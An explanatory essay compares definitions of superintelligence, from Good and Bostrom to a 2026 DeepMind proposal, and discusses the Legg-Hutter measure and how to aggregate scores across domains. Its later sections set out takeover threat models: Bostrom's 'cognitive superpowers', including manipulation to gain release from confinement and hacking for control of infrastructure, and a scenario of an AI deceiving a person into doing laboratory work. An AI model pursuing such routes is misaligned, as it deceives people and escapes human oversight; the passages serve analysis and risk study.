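# Definitions of superintelligence and whether they require broad cognitive ability

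## What superintelligence has been taken to mean

Nearly everyone who writes about superintelligence agrees that it means cognitive ability far beyond the human level, or a system that has it, but they disagree about how broad that ability must be. Some would not call a machine superintelligent if it outdid every living mathematician but could not follow an ordinary quarrel between neighbours. Others would, provided its mathematics gave it enough power over events. A few think the question has no good answer, because "smarter than humans" does not mark a point on any single scale. The choice of definition matters in practice because companies and legislators attach safeguards and duties to terms like this one.

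Most of the argument depends on the word *domain*, which means a kind of cognitive task, such as mathematics, persuasion or ethical reasoning. The *breadth condition* requires a system to exceed humans in all or nearly all domains. There is no agreed list of domains, so whether a system meets the condition can depend on how they are divided. A machine that leads in nine of ten domains seems to lead in "nearly all" of them, but if the tenth, say practical judgment, is split into ten smaller domains, the same machine leads in only nine of nineteen. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is less capable than superintelligence and refers to an AI system about as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. AGI is broad by definition, and the dispute is over whether superintelligence must be broad too.

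### The definitions, from 1965 to 2014

In 1951, Alan Turing warned that if a machine can think, "it might think more intelligently than we do". Wilks (2019) traces the idea of artificial superintelligence to that remark and to the work of the mathematician I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good used this definition to argue that such a machine could design better machines than people can, since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. Those machines would design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The definition covers every intellectual activity, but the argument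 requires only machine design, a difference that anticipates much of the later disagreement over breadth. A machine that was very bad at diplomacy, for example, could still start the explosion.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields, so a very fast calculator would not qualify. He left open whether the intellect is a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and whether it has conscious experience. He excluded companies and the scientific community, although they can do things that no individual can. In his view they are not intellects, and they also fail the breadth condition because they do much worse than one human brain in many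 fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reconstructs Good's argument premise by premise and distinguishes three grades of system. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", which he equates with superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers lists no domains. For simplicity, he assumes a measure that gives every system an intelligence value. He grants that many people reject any such measure, and later restates the argument in terms of particular capacities, such as programming ability.

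Later authors tend to start from Bostrom's tentative definition in *Superintelligence* (2014): a mind is superintelligent if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Müller and Bostrom quote it in their poll of AI experts, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Bostrom notes that the chess program Deep Fritz does not meet this definition because it is smart only at chess. He adds that superintelligence limited to one domain could still be important, and he accepts the term for such cases if the speaker states the restriction. An "engineering superintelligence", for example, would vastly outperform the best current human minds in engineering.

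The narrow use of "superintelligence" dates to Bostrom's 2014 definition and does not appear in the 1998 one. Calling a program "superintelligent at mathematics" follows Bostrom's usage exactly, but problems arise when "at mathematics" is left out.

Bostrom's wording also shifts within the book. In a second version, which Wilks quotes, superintelligence means outperforming the "best current human minds" across "many very general cognitive domains". Comparing a system with the best minds rather than humans in general is stricter, but this version requires superiority in only "many" domains instead of "virtually all". A system with one or two serious gaps might therefore meet the second definition but not the first.

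### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's book also divides superintelligence into three forms, according to how a mind outdoes ours. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, describes a speed superintelligence as one that does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together and does best on tasks that split into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence carries out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do at all, just as humans do things that other animals cannot.

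These forms do not fit the definitions neatly. According to the summary, a quality superintelligence need not be better or faster than people at the things people can already do. Such a mind could therefore fail a strict reading of the book's definition, which requires a lead in "virtually all domains". Bostrom and Chalmers also disagree about speed. Chalmers stipulates that an increase in speed alone is not an increase in intelligence, so a perfect copy of an ordinary human mind running a million times faster would be a speed superintelligence for Bostrom but would not even reach AI+ for Chalmers. The collective form is in tension with the 1998 paper, which excluded the scientific community partly because it is made up of many minds.

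Bostrom answers the worry that the three forms of superintelligence are too different to share a name. He separates what a system can do directly from what it can do indirectly, by first building something else. The forms differ in direct reach, but each could eventually produce the others, so their indirect reach is the same. If that holds, a system's shortfall in some domain may be only temporary. Whether the system counts as superintelligent would then depend on whether it gets credit now for abilities it could acquire later, which few definitions address.

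### Four choices in every definition

Each definition above either specifies or leaves vague which domains count, how large the lead must be, whom the system must beat, and whether it is judged by what it can do or what it does. Google DeepMind's 2026 definition involves the same four choices.

Good's "all" is the strictest wording on domains, and taken literally nothing could satisfy it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Superintelligent*, a 2016 entry on the AI Alignment Forum, illustrates the problem with noughts and crosses. A careful adult can play the game perfectly, so no machine can beat one, let alone by a wide margin. His definition therefore requires a system to be either strongly superhuman or at least optimal, meaning that nothing could do better, in every cognitive domain. Bostrom's "practically" and "virtually" address the same difficulty more loosely and also allow other exceptions. His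 phrase "of interest" loosens the definition further because he does not specify whose interest counts. One formal alternative, the Legg-Hutter score, needs no list of domains because it averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks, giving simpler tasks more weight.

The margin is even vaguer. "Far", "much" and "greatly" have no units, and Chalmers's comparison with a mouse is vivid but hard to measure against. Chalmers acknowledges that almost any claim about runaway growth in intelligence that holds on one scale will fail on some rescaled version of it, such as a logarithmic one. A hundredfold lead, for example, is a gap of only two on a base-ten logarithmic scale. One solution he considers is to define the margin as a ratio, such as 100 times human intelligence. Steady proportional gains would then eventually reach it. If each generation of machines is 10 percent more intelligent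 than the last, 49 generations are enough. But a ratio makes sense only if intelligence has a true zero and equal units, and nobody has shown that it does. Yudkowsky uses a rougher distinction. A system is weakly superhuman in a domain if it beats all humans most of the time and most humans all of the time, and strongly superhuman if it beats all humans by a significant margin.

Authors compare machines with different people, sometimes without saying so. Definitions of *human-level* AI usually take an ordinary person as the yardstick. Bostrom reports surveys that asked experts about machines able to do most human professions at least as well as "a typical human", and Chalmers's lowest grade uses the average human. Definitions of *superintelligence* mostly use the best humans instead, but "the best" can mean two things. Good's machine must surpass any person in all intellectual activities,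 so it has to beat the leading chemist at chemistry and the leading negotiator at negotiation. Chalmers compares a system with the single most intelligent human, who is presumably no match for the specialists in most of their fields. None of these authors uses a large organisation as the yardstick. That would be harder to beat than either, because organisations can do things that no individual can, as Bostrom concedes in his remark about companies.

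"Better than any human" would also become a harder test over time if people improved their own brains with drugs or implants. Chalmers avoids this by fixing the baseline at current human standards and by counting people with non-biological cognitive parts as artificial systems. Bostrom also fixes the baseline by specifying the "best current human minds".

The last choice, whether to define superintelligence by capacity or by performance, gets the least attention. Good describes a machine that "can" surpass people, which refers to capacity, while Bostrom's 2014 definition refers to "performance". In 1998 Bostrom used both kinds of wording within a few months, with "much smarter" in the paper and "greatly outperforms" in *FAQ* (Bostrom, 1998). The difference matters mainly when a system has an ability but does not use it, because it does not want to, because someone has restricted it, or because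 it has shut off part of its own reasoning. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour and by dispositions to behave, so an unused ability still counts. He admits that there is no sharp line between circumstances that stop a system from showing a capacity and those that mean it never had the capacity. A shortage of computing resources could be either.

| Definition | Domains | Margin | Compared with | Capacity or performance |
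|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | All intellectual activities | "Far surpass" | Any person, however clever | Capacity |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Practically every field | "Much smarter" | The best human brains | Not settled |
| Chalmers, 2010 (AI++) | None listed; one overall measure | As human over mouse | The most intelligent human | Behaviour and dispositions to behave |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Virtually all domains of interest | "Greatly exceeds" | Humans, not further specified | Performance |
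| Yudkowsky, 2016 | All cognitive domains | Significant, or optimal play | All humans | Performance |

### Three views, and what divides them

The definitions in the table tend to require broad ability, and many authors keep that requirement. In their view, a superintelligence must far exceed humans in nearly every domain, so a machine with a serious gap does not qualify, however capable it is in other domains.

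The opposing view is that superiority in a few powerful domains is enough. Its defenders care about what a system could bring about, and they doubt that it would need social grace or literary taste to have large effects. Bostrom's book gives this view some support. *Superintelligence 8*, another summary from the same reading group, covers his discussion of how much ability a system would need to colonise and reshape much of the reachable universe. The discussion assumes that the system is patient, careful about existential risks and unopposed, although a system in the real world would have opponents. Under these assumptions, he concludes that some skill sets strong in only a few narrow areas would suffice. The intelligence humans already have would also suffice, so the test cannot by itself define superintelligence.

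A third group rejects how both camps frame the question. It argues that if intelligence is a collection of separate abilities with no common measure, "far above human" has no definite meaning for a system that far exceeds humans in some abilities and falls below them in others. Neither camp would then be able to say where the threshold lies.

These views differ partly over a question of fact, whether a machine can be very strong in one area without being strong in most others. The choice between the broad and narrow definitions matters a great deal if a machine can become a superb scientist without becoming good at nearly everything else. If it can't, the choice will hardly matter, because both definitions will cover the same machines.

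Another dispute concerns goals. A *final goal* is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a mind far cleverer than any person might care only about computing digits of pi. The thesis is easiest to accept if intelligence means skill at finding effective means to whatever goal a system has. Critics reply that general intelligence includes the ability to question whether one's goals are worth having. If they are right, a machine without this ability may not meet the breadth condition for superintelligence. A system might also be able to question its goals but have disabled the reasoning it would need to do so. Whether it still qualifies depends on whether superintelligence is defined by capacity or by performance.

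Policies and laws need a more precise standard than "virtually all". They use *capability thresholds*, stated levels of ability at which a label, a safeguard or a legal duty begins to apply, so their drafters have to settle in advance questions that philosophers can leave open. Some of the disagreement may also be merely verbal, since two people can agree about everything a machine can do and how dangerous it is, yet disagree about whether to call it superintelligent.

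## The view that a superintelligence must surpass humans in nearly every domain

The simplest argument for the breadth condition is that too many machines would qualify without it. If far exceeding humans at a single task were enough, the chess programs and calculators that Bostrom's definitions exclude would be superintelligent, although they can do nothing else.

This argument doesn't justify requiring superiority in nearly every domain, because a definition that required it in, say, ten important domains would also exclude chess programs. Its defenders also need a reason to think that breadth itself matters.

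One reason to require broad ability is that new problems keep arising. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) compare the chess champion Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. People who move from physics to biology, or from law to politics, also take considerable skill with them. A machine far ahead of humans in nearly every domain would presumably have such transferable skill, because nobody could have prepared it separately for each domain.

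Breadth is good evidence that a system can handle new problems only if the system also does well in domains its designers did not have in mind. Legg and Hutter point out that a computer could get a respectable IQ score by combining separate programs for tasks such as number sequences and verbal analogies, yet be nearly useless at anything else. A large enough collection of such programs might cover a long list of domains.

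*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) takes the point about new problems further and drops the list of domains. Since the space of possible skills is effectively unbounded, it proposes measuring how quickly a system adapts to a new task instead of testing skills one by one. The target is a system that can adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and to useful tasks outside the human range. This still requires breadth, but in what a system could learn rather than in what it can do now. A machine that knew no law today but could outdo every judge after a week of study would meet this condition but fail one based on present performance.

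The remaining argument is that as long as humans do something important better than machines, they have work that machines cannot take over and perhaps a way to check machines or bargain with them. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, expect tasks that still require humans to become economic bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them. Once the last important bottleneck has gone, people no longer have an important domain in which they are better. A threshold at nearly every domain marks that point, unlike a threshold at mathematics or engineering alone. But the argument assumes that the last domains to go would give people some leverage. If the only thing they still did better were judging poetry, they might have lost that leverage long before.

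### Google DeepMind's definition

In June 2026, Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published a demanding version of the breadth condition. They set artificial general intelligence (AGI) at roughly the level of the median human, and define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system with superhuman abilities "across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and activity". They exclude two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each is superhuman in only one domain.

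The earlier definitions compare a machine with individuals, whether typical people or the best specialists. Genewein and colleagues compare it with large groups of experts, because one ASI might consist of millions of copies working in parallel, making it hard to classify as an individual or a collective. They use the best result that a large, well-coordinated group could achieve, either through its best member or through a team of the ideal size, so that the distinction doesn't matter. This answers Bostrom's complaint that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community, since the group can choose its best conversationalist to speak for it.

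They then quantify this standard. An ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology and cultural resources, such as textbooks, available in 2010. They compare such a group to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. A group of 20,000 experts would spend 200,000 person-years on the problem. The ASI should also be faster, "say by a factor of 10 or more", so it would have at most a year to do the same work.

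Like Chalmers, they fix the human baseline in time, in their case because better tools and education make people more capable. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by building an ASI and giving it the task. Ten years with 2010 technology would not be enough for that. A drawback of the fixed date is that a system could pass the test and still lose to a present-day research field that uses present-day AI.

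Genewein and colleagues also considered and rejected a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of humans. This comes closer than their own definition to the idea that people have nothing left to fall back on, because it directly tests whether human help still makes a difference. They rejected it partly because it sets a higher bar, potentially much higher if people can use AI to amplify their abilities far into the superhuman range. It could also mislead people into thinking that humans would have no role, when humans would still be needed to use the system to produce things that humans find worthwhile.

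The choice between these definitions affects how much the fall-back argument can support. A machine could beat the experts of 2010 in every domain while people with modern tools could improve its work in many of them. It would still be an ASI by the definition that Genewein and colleagues adopt.

They concede that a system at expert level, but not above it, in a broad set of tasks would arguably also be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI. No living person is an expert in everything, so a system can surpass any individual through breadth alone, even if it never outperforms specialists. They also expect real systems to have uneven abilities, with the first AGI already superhuman at many tasks, but they do not say how many gaps "virtually all" permits. They think they do not need a sharp threshold because they see intelligence as a continuum, a view they take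 from the Legg-Hutter score.

### The Legg-Hutter score

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are also among the authors of *From AGI to ASI*, set out to turn an informal idea into mathematics. The idea is that intelligence is an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent, in their framework, takes actions one after another. After each action the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The environment might be a game of chess, a maze or a coin-guessing contest, and the rewards define what counts as success in it. The score of an agent is:

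Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π (pi) is the agent, understood as a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or the probabilities of the possible actions.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
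- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular universal computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
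- Σ (sigma) means that one adds up the results, and Υ (upsilon) is the total.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter justify giving simple ones more weight by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a complicated polynomial also fits these four numbers and gives 58 next. If simple environments count for more, agents that prefer simple explanations will do better on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The principle is a rule for choosing between hypotheses, and one can accept it without agreeing that success at simple tasks should count for more in a measure of intelligence.

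The chess computer Deep Blue receives a very high reward in chess, but chess has a small weight in the score, and Deep Blue receives little reward in other environments. Legg and Hutter compare it with an extremely simple learning program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. The program picks the action with the best record 90 percent of the time and a random one otherwise. It would lose every game of chess to Deep Blue, but it has a higher score because it can exploit simple regularities in a great many environments.

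The formula also limits how much a single failure can lower an agent's score. Suppose an agent earns nothing in an environment whose shortest description is 30 bits long. That environment has a weight of 2^(−30), and the most the agent could have earned there is 1, so the failure lowers its score by at most about a billionth of a point, on a scale that ends just short of 1.

Losing an ability that many environments require lowers an agent's score much more than failing in just one of them. One of Legg and Hutter's examples is an environment that rewards the agent whenever its action differs from its previous one. The table-keeping program cannot exploit this because it does not keep track of its last action, and it will have the same problem wherever the right action depends on the previous one. If an ability makes the difference between full reward and none in a million environments of 30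 bits each, losing it lowers the score by about a thousandth of a point, a million times as much as failing in one of those environments. If the ability is also necessary in one very simple environment of 10 bits, the score falls by about another thousandth.

This gives defenders of breadth a way to say which gaps are serious. Lacking memory or the ability to plan ahead matters far more than failing at one odd task. But the score does not impose the breadth condition, because it is a weighted average, and an agent can offset losses in some environments with gains in others. The domains that people care about most may also carry little weight. A program that describes a divorce negotiation will be very long, because it has to describe the couple, their lawyers and much of their history. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), environments of 100 bits or less determine the score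 almost completely, although almost all environments are more complex than that. Whether this is right depends on the reference machine, since each extra bit halves the weight of an environment but can double the number of environments. If it is right, a machine could be very bad at dealing with people and still score close to the maximum.

The agent with the maximum score is AIXI, a theoretical construction by Hutter that considers every computable environment it might be in and chooses the action with the best expected result. No computer could run it exactly. Genewein and colleagues note that even AIXI does best only on average and does not get the highest possible reward in every environment. A definition that required superiority in every domain could therefore exclude the most intelligent agent possible under the theory, which is another reason to write "virtually all".

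The word "far" is also hard to apply to this score, because every score lies strictly between 0 and 1. Some environments give full reward whatever the agent does, and others give none. Chalmers's suggested margin of 100 times human intelligence would be impossible if a person scored above 0.01. Nobody knows what a person would score, but Legg and Hutter suspect that it might not be very high compared with the scores of some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses.

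Genewein and colleagues say they do not use the score literally. One modification they discuss would limit it to tasks of current and future human interest, which would bring it closer to their own definition of ASI. A strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI, so they also mention giving such tasks more weight instead.

### The choice of reference machine

The weights in the Legg-Hutter score depend on program lengths, which depend on the computer that runs the programs. A description that takes 40 bits on one machine may take 70 on another. Kolmogorov complexity is still useful for many purposes because changing the machine alters every length by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. A difference of 30 bits is negligible in a description of a million bits, but it can change an environment's weight in the Legg-Hutter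 score by a factor of about a billion.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much the choice of reference machine can distort intelligence scores. Suppose AIXI is set up for an ordinary reference machine and placed in an environment where its first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. Any universal machine can run a program for this environment, so one can design a machine on which the program is so short that the environment gets 99.9 percent of the total weight. Measured with that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, as does any other agent certain to take the same first action, while any agent certain to take a different first action scores at least 0.999.

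They also prove the reverse, that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it a score as close to the maximum as one likes. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective". The objection is somewhat more persuasive because Hutter helped invent the measure. It is also a problem for anyone who wants the score to capture breadth, because on a rigged machine the score depends almost entirely on one environment.

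Legg and Hutter anticipated this difficulty in 2007, but not its extent. They suggested allowing only simple reference machines and expected that switching between them would make little difference for highly intelligent agents. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) built a practical test by drawing random programs from one simple machine. The results stayed qualitatively the same when they made minor modifications to the machine. This is weak evidence because they tried only one basic design, but it suggests that the difficulty arises mainly with deliberately rigged machines.

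The obvious next step is to ban unnatural machines, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to do it. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt to rank universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, which failed because the calculation does not settle on a stable ranking. One could instead require that a machine have a short translation program to and from some standard machine, but that leaves open which machine should be the standard. The requirement may also exclude few unnatural machines. In one of Leike and Hutter's constructions, the machine makes AIXI follow an arbitrary policy as long as AIXI expects more than a chosen fraction of the possible reward. If that fraction is a thousandth, the rigged machine needs only about ten extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers a partial answer by showing that a good class of machines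 would have to rule out giving universal machines arbitrary weights, but this is only a condition that a solution must meet.

Some researchers have recently built human interests into the measure instead of looking for a neutral machine. Genewein and colleagues suggest that choosing the machine could be a gentle way to give relevant tasks more weight. They say this might mean, in practice, collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a general predictor on it.

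In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) uses a language model as the reference machine for estimating the difficulty of test items. In his test, a system must continue a sequence such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", where the pattern is Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy. An item is rated easier if the reference model can be led to the right continuation by a prompt whose wording is probable, given the part of the sequence already shown, and from which the model needs few steps to reach the answer. Difficulty can therefore be estimated before any person or machine has solved the item, which would be useful for testing systems that are more capable than their examiners. Using a fairly small reference model, he tested twelve language models and found that their success fell as the estimated difficulty rose, with a rank correlation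 of −0.79.

His method makes the reference machine much less arbitrary but ties the measure to human culture. That seems acceptable for a definition that refers to domains of human interest. But the test only covers continuing sequences. Legg and Hutter had already objected to an earlier version from 1998, arguing that an agent that merely predicts does not have to act, and that success in the world requires more than being "an insightful spectator".

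*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats the Legg-Hutter score as one of a family of measures, each of which adds up an agent's rewards with its own set of weights. On this view, the argument about reference machines is about how much each task should count. Anyone who lists human domains instead of using computable environments still has to decide how much each one counts, and whether strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

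### Combining scores across domains

Suppose there are five domains and human experts score 100 in each. System A scores 130 in all five. System B scores 300 in four of them and 20 in the fifth. Which system is closer to superintelligence depends on how one combines the scores.

| Rule | System A | System B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 130 | 244 | B |
| Geometric mean | 130 | About 175 | B |
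| Harmonic mean | 130 | About 79 | A |
| Lowest score | 130 | 20 | A |
| Share of domains at 120 or more | 100% | 80% | A |

B ranks higher under the arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, because its enormous lead in four domains easily outweighs its failure in the fifth. The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the product of the five scores, penalizes a very low score more. B still ranks higher, and would do so until its weak score fell below about 5. The harmonic mean, which is 5 divided by the sum of 1/score for each domain, penalizes low scores even more and puts A ahead.

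Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, shows that the first four rules in the table belong to one family, in which an exponent sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. The exponent is 1 for the arithmetic mean, 0 for the geometric mean and −1 for the harmonic mean. As it approaches negative infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. The verdict on Systems A and B changes at an exponent of about −0.4, and it would be hard to find an independent reason to choose an exponent on one side of that value rather than the other.

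Fourati proposes averaging the results over all exponents from −1 to 1. He applied this measure to published scores for two models in ten cognitive domains, where 100 percent is the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 58 percent by the arithmetic mean but 24 percent by his measure, because it had scored zero at storing new long-term memories. GPT-4, from 2023, fell from 27 to 7 percent. He argues that gaps should be penalised because abilities depend on one another, as reasoning does on memory, so the weakest one can hold back the whole system. But he rejects using the lowest score alone, since it changes only when the weakest domain improves.

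*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) uses a weighted geometric mean of ten abilities, partly to penalise lopsided systems. In the example above, the geometric mean does not penalise B enough to put it behind A. However, both Fourati and Chojecki cap scores at a reference level, such as that of an educated adult or an expert team, so a system gets no credit for exceeding it. If scores in the example were capped at 100, A would score 100 by either mean, while B would have an arithmetic mean of 84 and a geometric mean of about 72, so A would rank higher. Such a cap makes sense for judging whether a system has reached the human level, but a measure of superintelligence has to include performance above that level. Without a cap, a big enough lead in some domains can outweigh almost any weakness in the others.

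The phrase "virtually all domains" suggests counting the domains in which a system is far enough ahead and checking whether the count is close to the total, rather than taking any kind of average. Chojecki measures generality in this way, as the share of task families in which a system's average result reaches a set threshold. By this rule, A passes with 100 percent, and B, at 80 percent, most likely fails. The rule is also practical because it only requires someone to judge whether a system is above or below a line in each domain. It does not matter whether 300 means three times as good as 100, so critics who doubt that there is any principled scale of intelligence have less to object to.

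But the threshold of 120 is arbitrary, and a small change in a system's scores can have a large effect on the result. A system that scores 119 in all five domains would get 0 percent, far behind B, although it beats the human experts in every domain. It is also unclear whether 80 percent, or even 95 percent, counts as "virtually all", and the percentage depends on how one divides the domains. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) makes a similar complaint about definitions of AGI. A phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort, and those choices largely determine whether a system qualifies.

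A count also does not reflect how bad the exceptions are. B's share would be the same if it scored 119 in its weak domain instead of 20. A definition could add a floor, for example by requiring at least human level in every domain and a large lead in nine out of ten. This would fit better than a count alone with the idea that people should have no domain left to fall back on, but it would also disqualify a system for a single trivial gap. The scores also don't show why B does so badly in the fifth domain. It may lack the ability or may have switched it off itself. And B would get 80 percent whether the fifth domain was wine tasting or judging whom to trust.

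## The view that superiority in a few powerful domains is enough

Counting all domains equally seems wrong to people who worry about what an AI system could do to the world. A system that could plan a war better than any general would matter a great deal even if it knew nothing about wine. On this view, a system crosses the important threshold when its abilities give it great power, even if it is weak in many other domains.

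The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives a careful version of this view in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). In his terms, a system has "advanced capabilities" if it beats even the most skilled people at certain kinds of work that, when done very well, "grant significant power in today's world". His examples include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion and political strategy. The system may consist of many smaller ones, but it should be able to automate the tasks almost completely. He does not require AGI or superintelligence, which he treats as stronger conditions.

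Carlsmith admits that his standard is imprecise, partly because the tasks that bring power change with technology and society. He deliberately set it low, so it includes some systems that might not be very threatening. He doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he preferred to err towards a necessary one.

Companies already act on thresholds in single domains. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level in cybersecurity and at first limited the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic had withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public in April. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* quotes Anthropic's view that AI models could now surpass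 "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Taken literally, that falls just short of Carlsmith's condition, which requires surpassing the best humans.

The philosopher Leonard Dung makes a similar point in a footnote to *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, where he calls it plausible that an AI superior to humans in some strategically important domains could overpower humanity "without being a superintelligence". He and Carlsmith argue that AI may reach the dangerous level of ability before it becomes superintelligent, which is compatible with the breadth condition. Neither proposes a narrower definition of the word. Their claim supports one only if "superintelligence" ought to mark the point at which a system becomes that powerful.

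### Bostrom's six superpowers

In his 2014 book, Bostrom lists the abilities he thinks would matter most to a system trying to take control of the world, and calls them *cognitive superpowers*. He prefers a list to a single score, such as an IQ, because a score gives little information about what a system can do.

| Superpower | What the system is good at | What it could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming and research into improving minds | Greater intelligence for itself |
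| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting and setting priorities | Distant goals, even against intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Understanding and persuading people | Human helpers, release from confinement, influence over states |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems | Computing power, money, control of infrastructure |
| Technology research | Designing advanced technologies | Military force, surveillance, the means to colonise space |
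| Economic productivity | Intellectual work that people will pay for | Wealth with which to buy influence and resources |

Bostrom counts an ability as one of these superpowers only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation, as *Superintelligence 8* explains, so only one agent can have a given superpower at a time. His list requires less breadth but a much bigger lead than Google DeepMind's definition of ASI, which requires beating tens of thousands of experts in virtually every domain. A system could meet DeepMind's definition without having a single superpower if a rival company owned an equally good system.

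Bostrom is unsure whether a system could have some of the superpowers for long without gaining the others. Building a machine with even one of them seems to him about as hard as building human-level AI. But he can imagine exceptions, such as a huge collective of human-like minds that is very productive but bad at strategy, or an engineering AI that designs molecular machines and has no other skills.

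### Turning one ability into the others

The full argument for the narrow view has four steps:

1. Some abilities, at a high enough level, give great power over events.
2. A system can have one or more of these abilities and still be weak in many other domains.
3. It can use the abilities it has to get any others it needs.
4. The word "superintelligence" should apply once a system has this kind of power or can get it.

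The human species is the best evidence that a few abilities can bring great power. Bostrom attributes our dominance to a slightly expanded set of mental faculties, which let people pass on knowledge so that it accumulates. In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objects that a much larger increase in brain size and complexity before humans appeared had no such effect. He suggests that a supercomputer may surpass us only as an elephant surpasses a mouse, without gaining that kind of dominance.

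Davis's objection is a problem for the claim that more intelligence always brings more power, but less so for the narrow view, which it may even support. If brains grew for millions of years with little effect until one particular ability appeared, having the right ability matters more than the overall level of intelligence. A member of the reading group similarly asked why Bostrom credits general intelligence and not specific improvements in storing and communicating information. However, this ability gave people power only slowly, through culture. Carlsmith points out that a single human without help or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

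A system with one of these abilities might be able to use it to gain the others. Intelligence amplification is the most direct route, since a system that is superb at AI research could build itself new skills, including social ones. A superb strategist might arrange to become the system that its programmers work hardest to improve. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a superb manipulator could get human AI researchers to help it, and a system good at hacking or earning money could use the proceeds for the same purpose.

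All of these routes depend on AI research, whether the system does it or gets people to do it. They will be slow if adding a new ability to an AI takes years of experiments and enormous computing power. But if it takes only a few days, a system's present weaknesses are a poor guide to what it will be able to do next month.

A builder does not need to have the ability it is building. The engineers who made Deep Blue could not have beaten Kasparov, but they could tell whether their machine was improving because every game of chess has a clear result. A system that was bad at judging whom to trust would find it much harder to test a new module for doing so, since betrayals are rare and may take years to be discovered.

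A system could also try to buy what it lacks. Members of the reading group discussed an AI that could only trade shares but did it so well that it acquired a large part of the world's wealth. One feared that this would disrupt the economy and give the AI's owners a dangerous amount of power. Another replied that people would close the stock markets, or make buyers sign paper contracts in person, before letting one trader become so dominant. Wealth is an especially fragile kind of power because it depends on other people continuing to honour it. Successful hacking does not need their consent, although they can still unplug the machines.

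The remaining option is to delegate. Bostrom retells a scenario from Yudkowsky in which an AI designs proteins far better than any human can and pays or deceives someone into doing the laboratory work. Bostrom notes that most of the steps, including finding a gullible helper, take no more than human intelligence, but they still require that much. The AI in this story can plan, write convincing messages and predict how strangers will react, while AlphaFold is skilled with proteins but can do none of these things.

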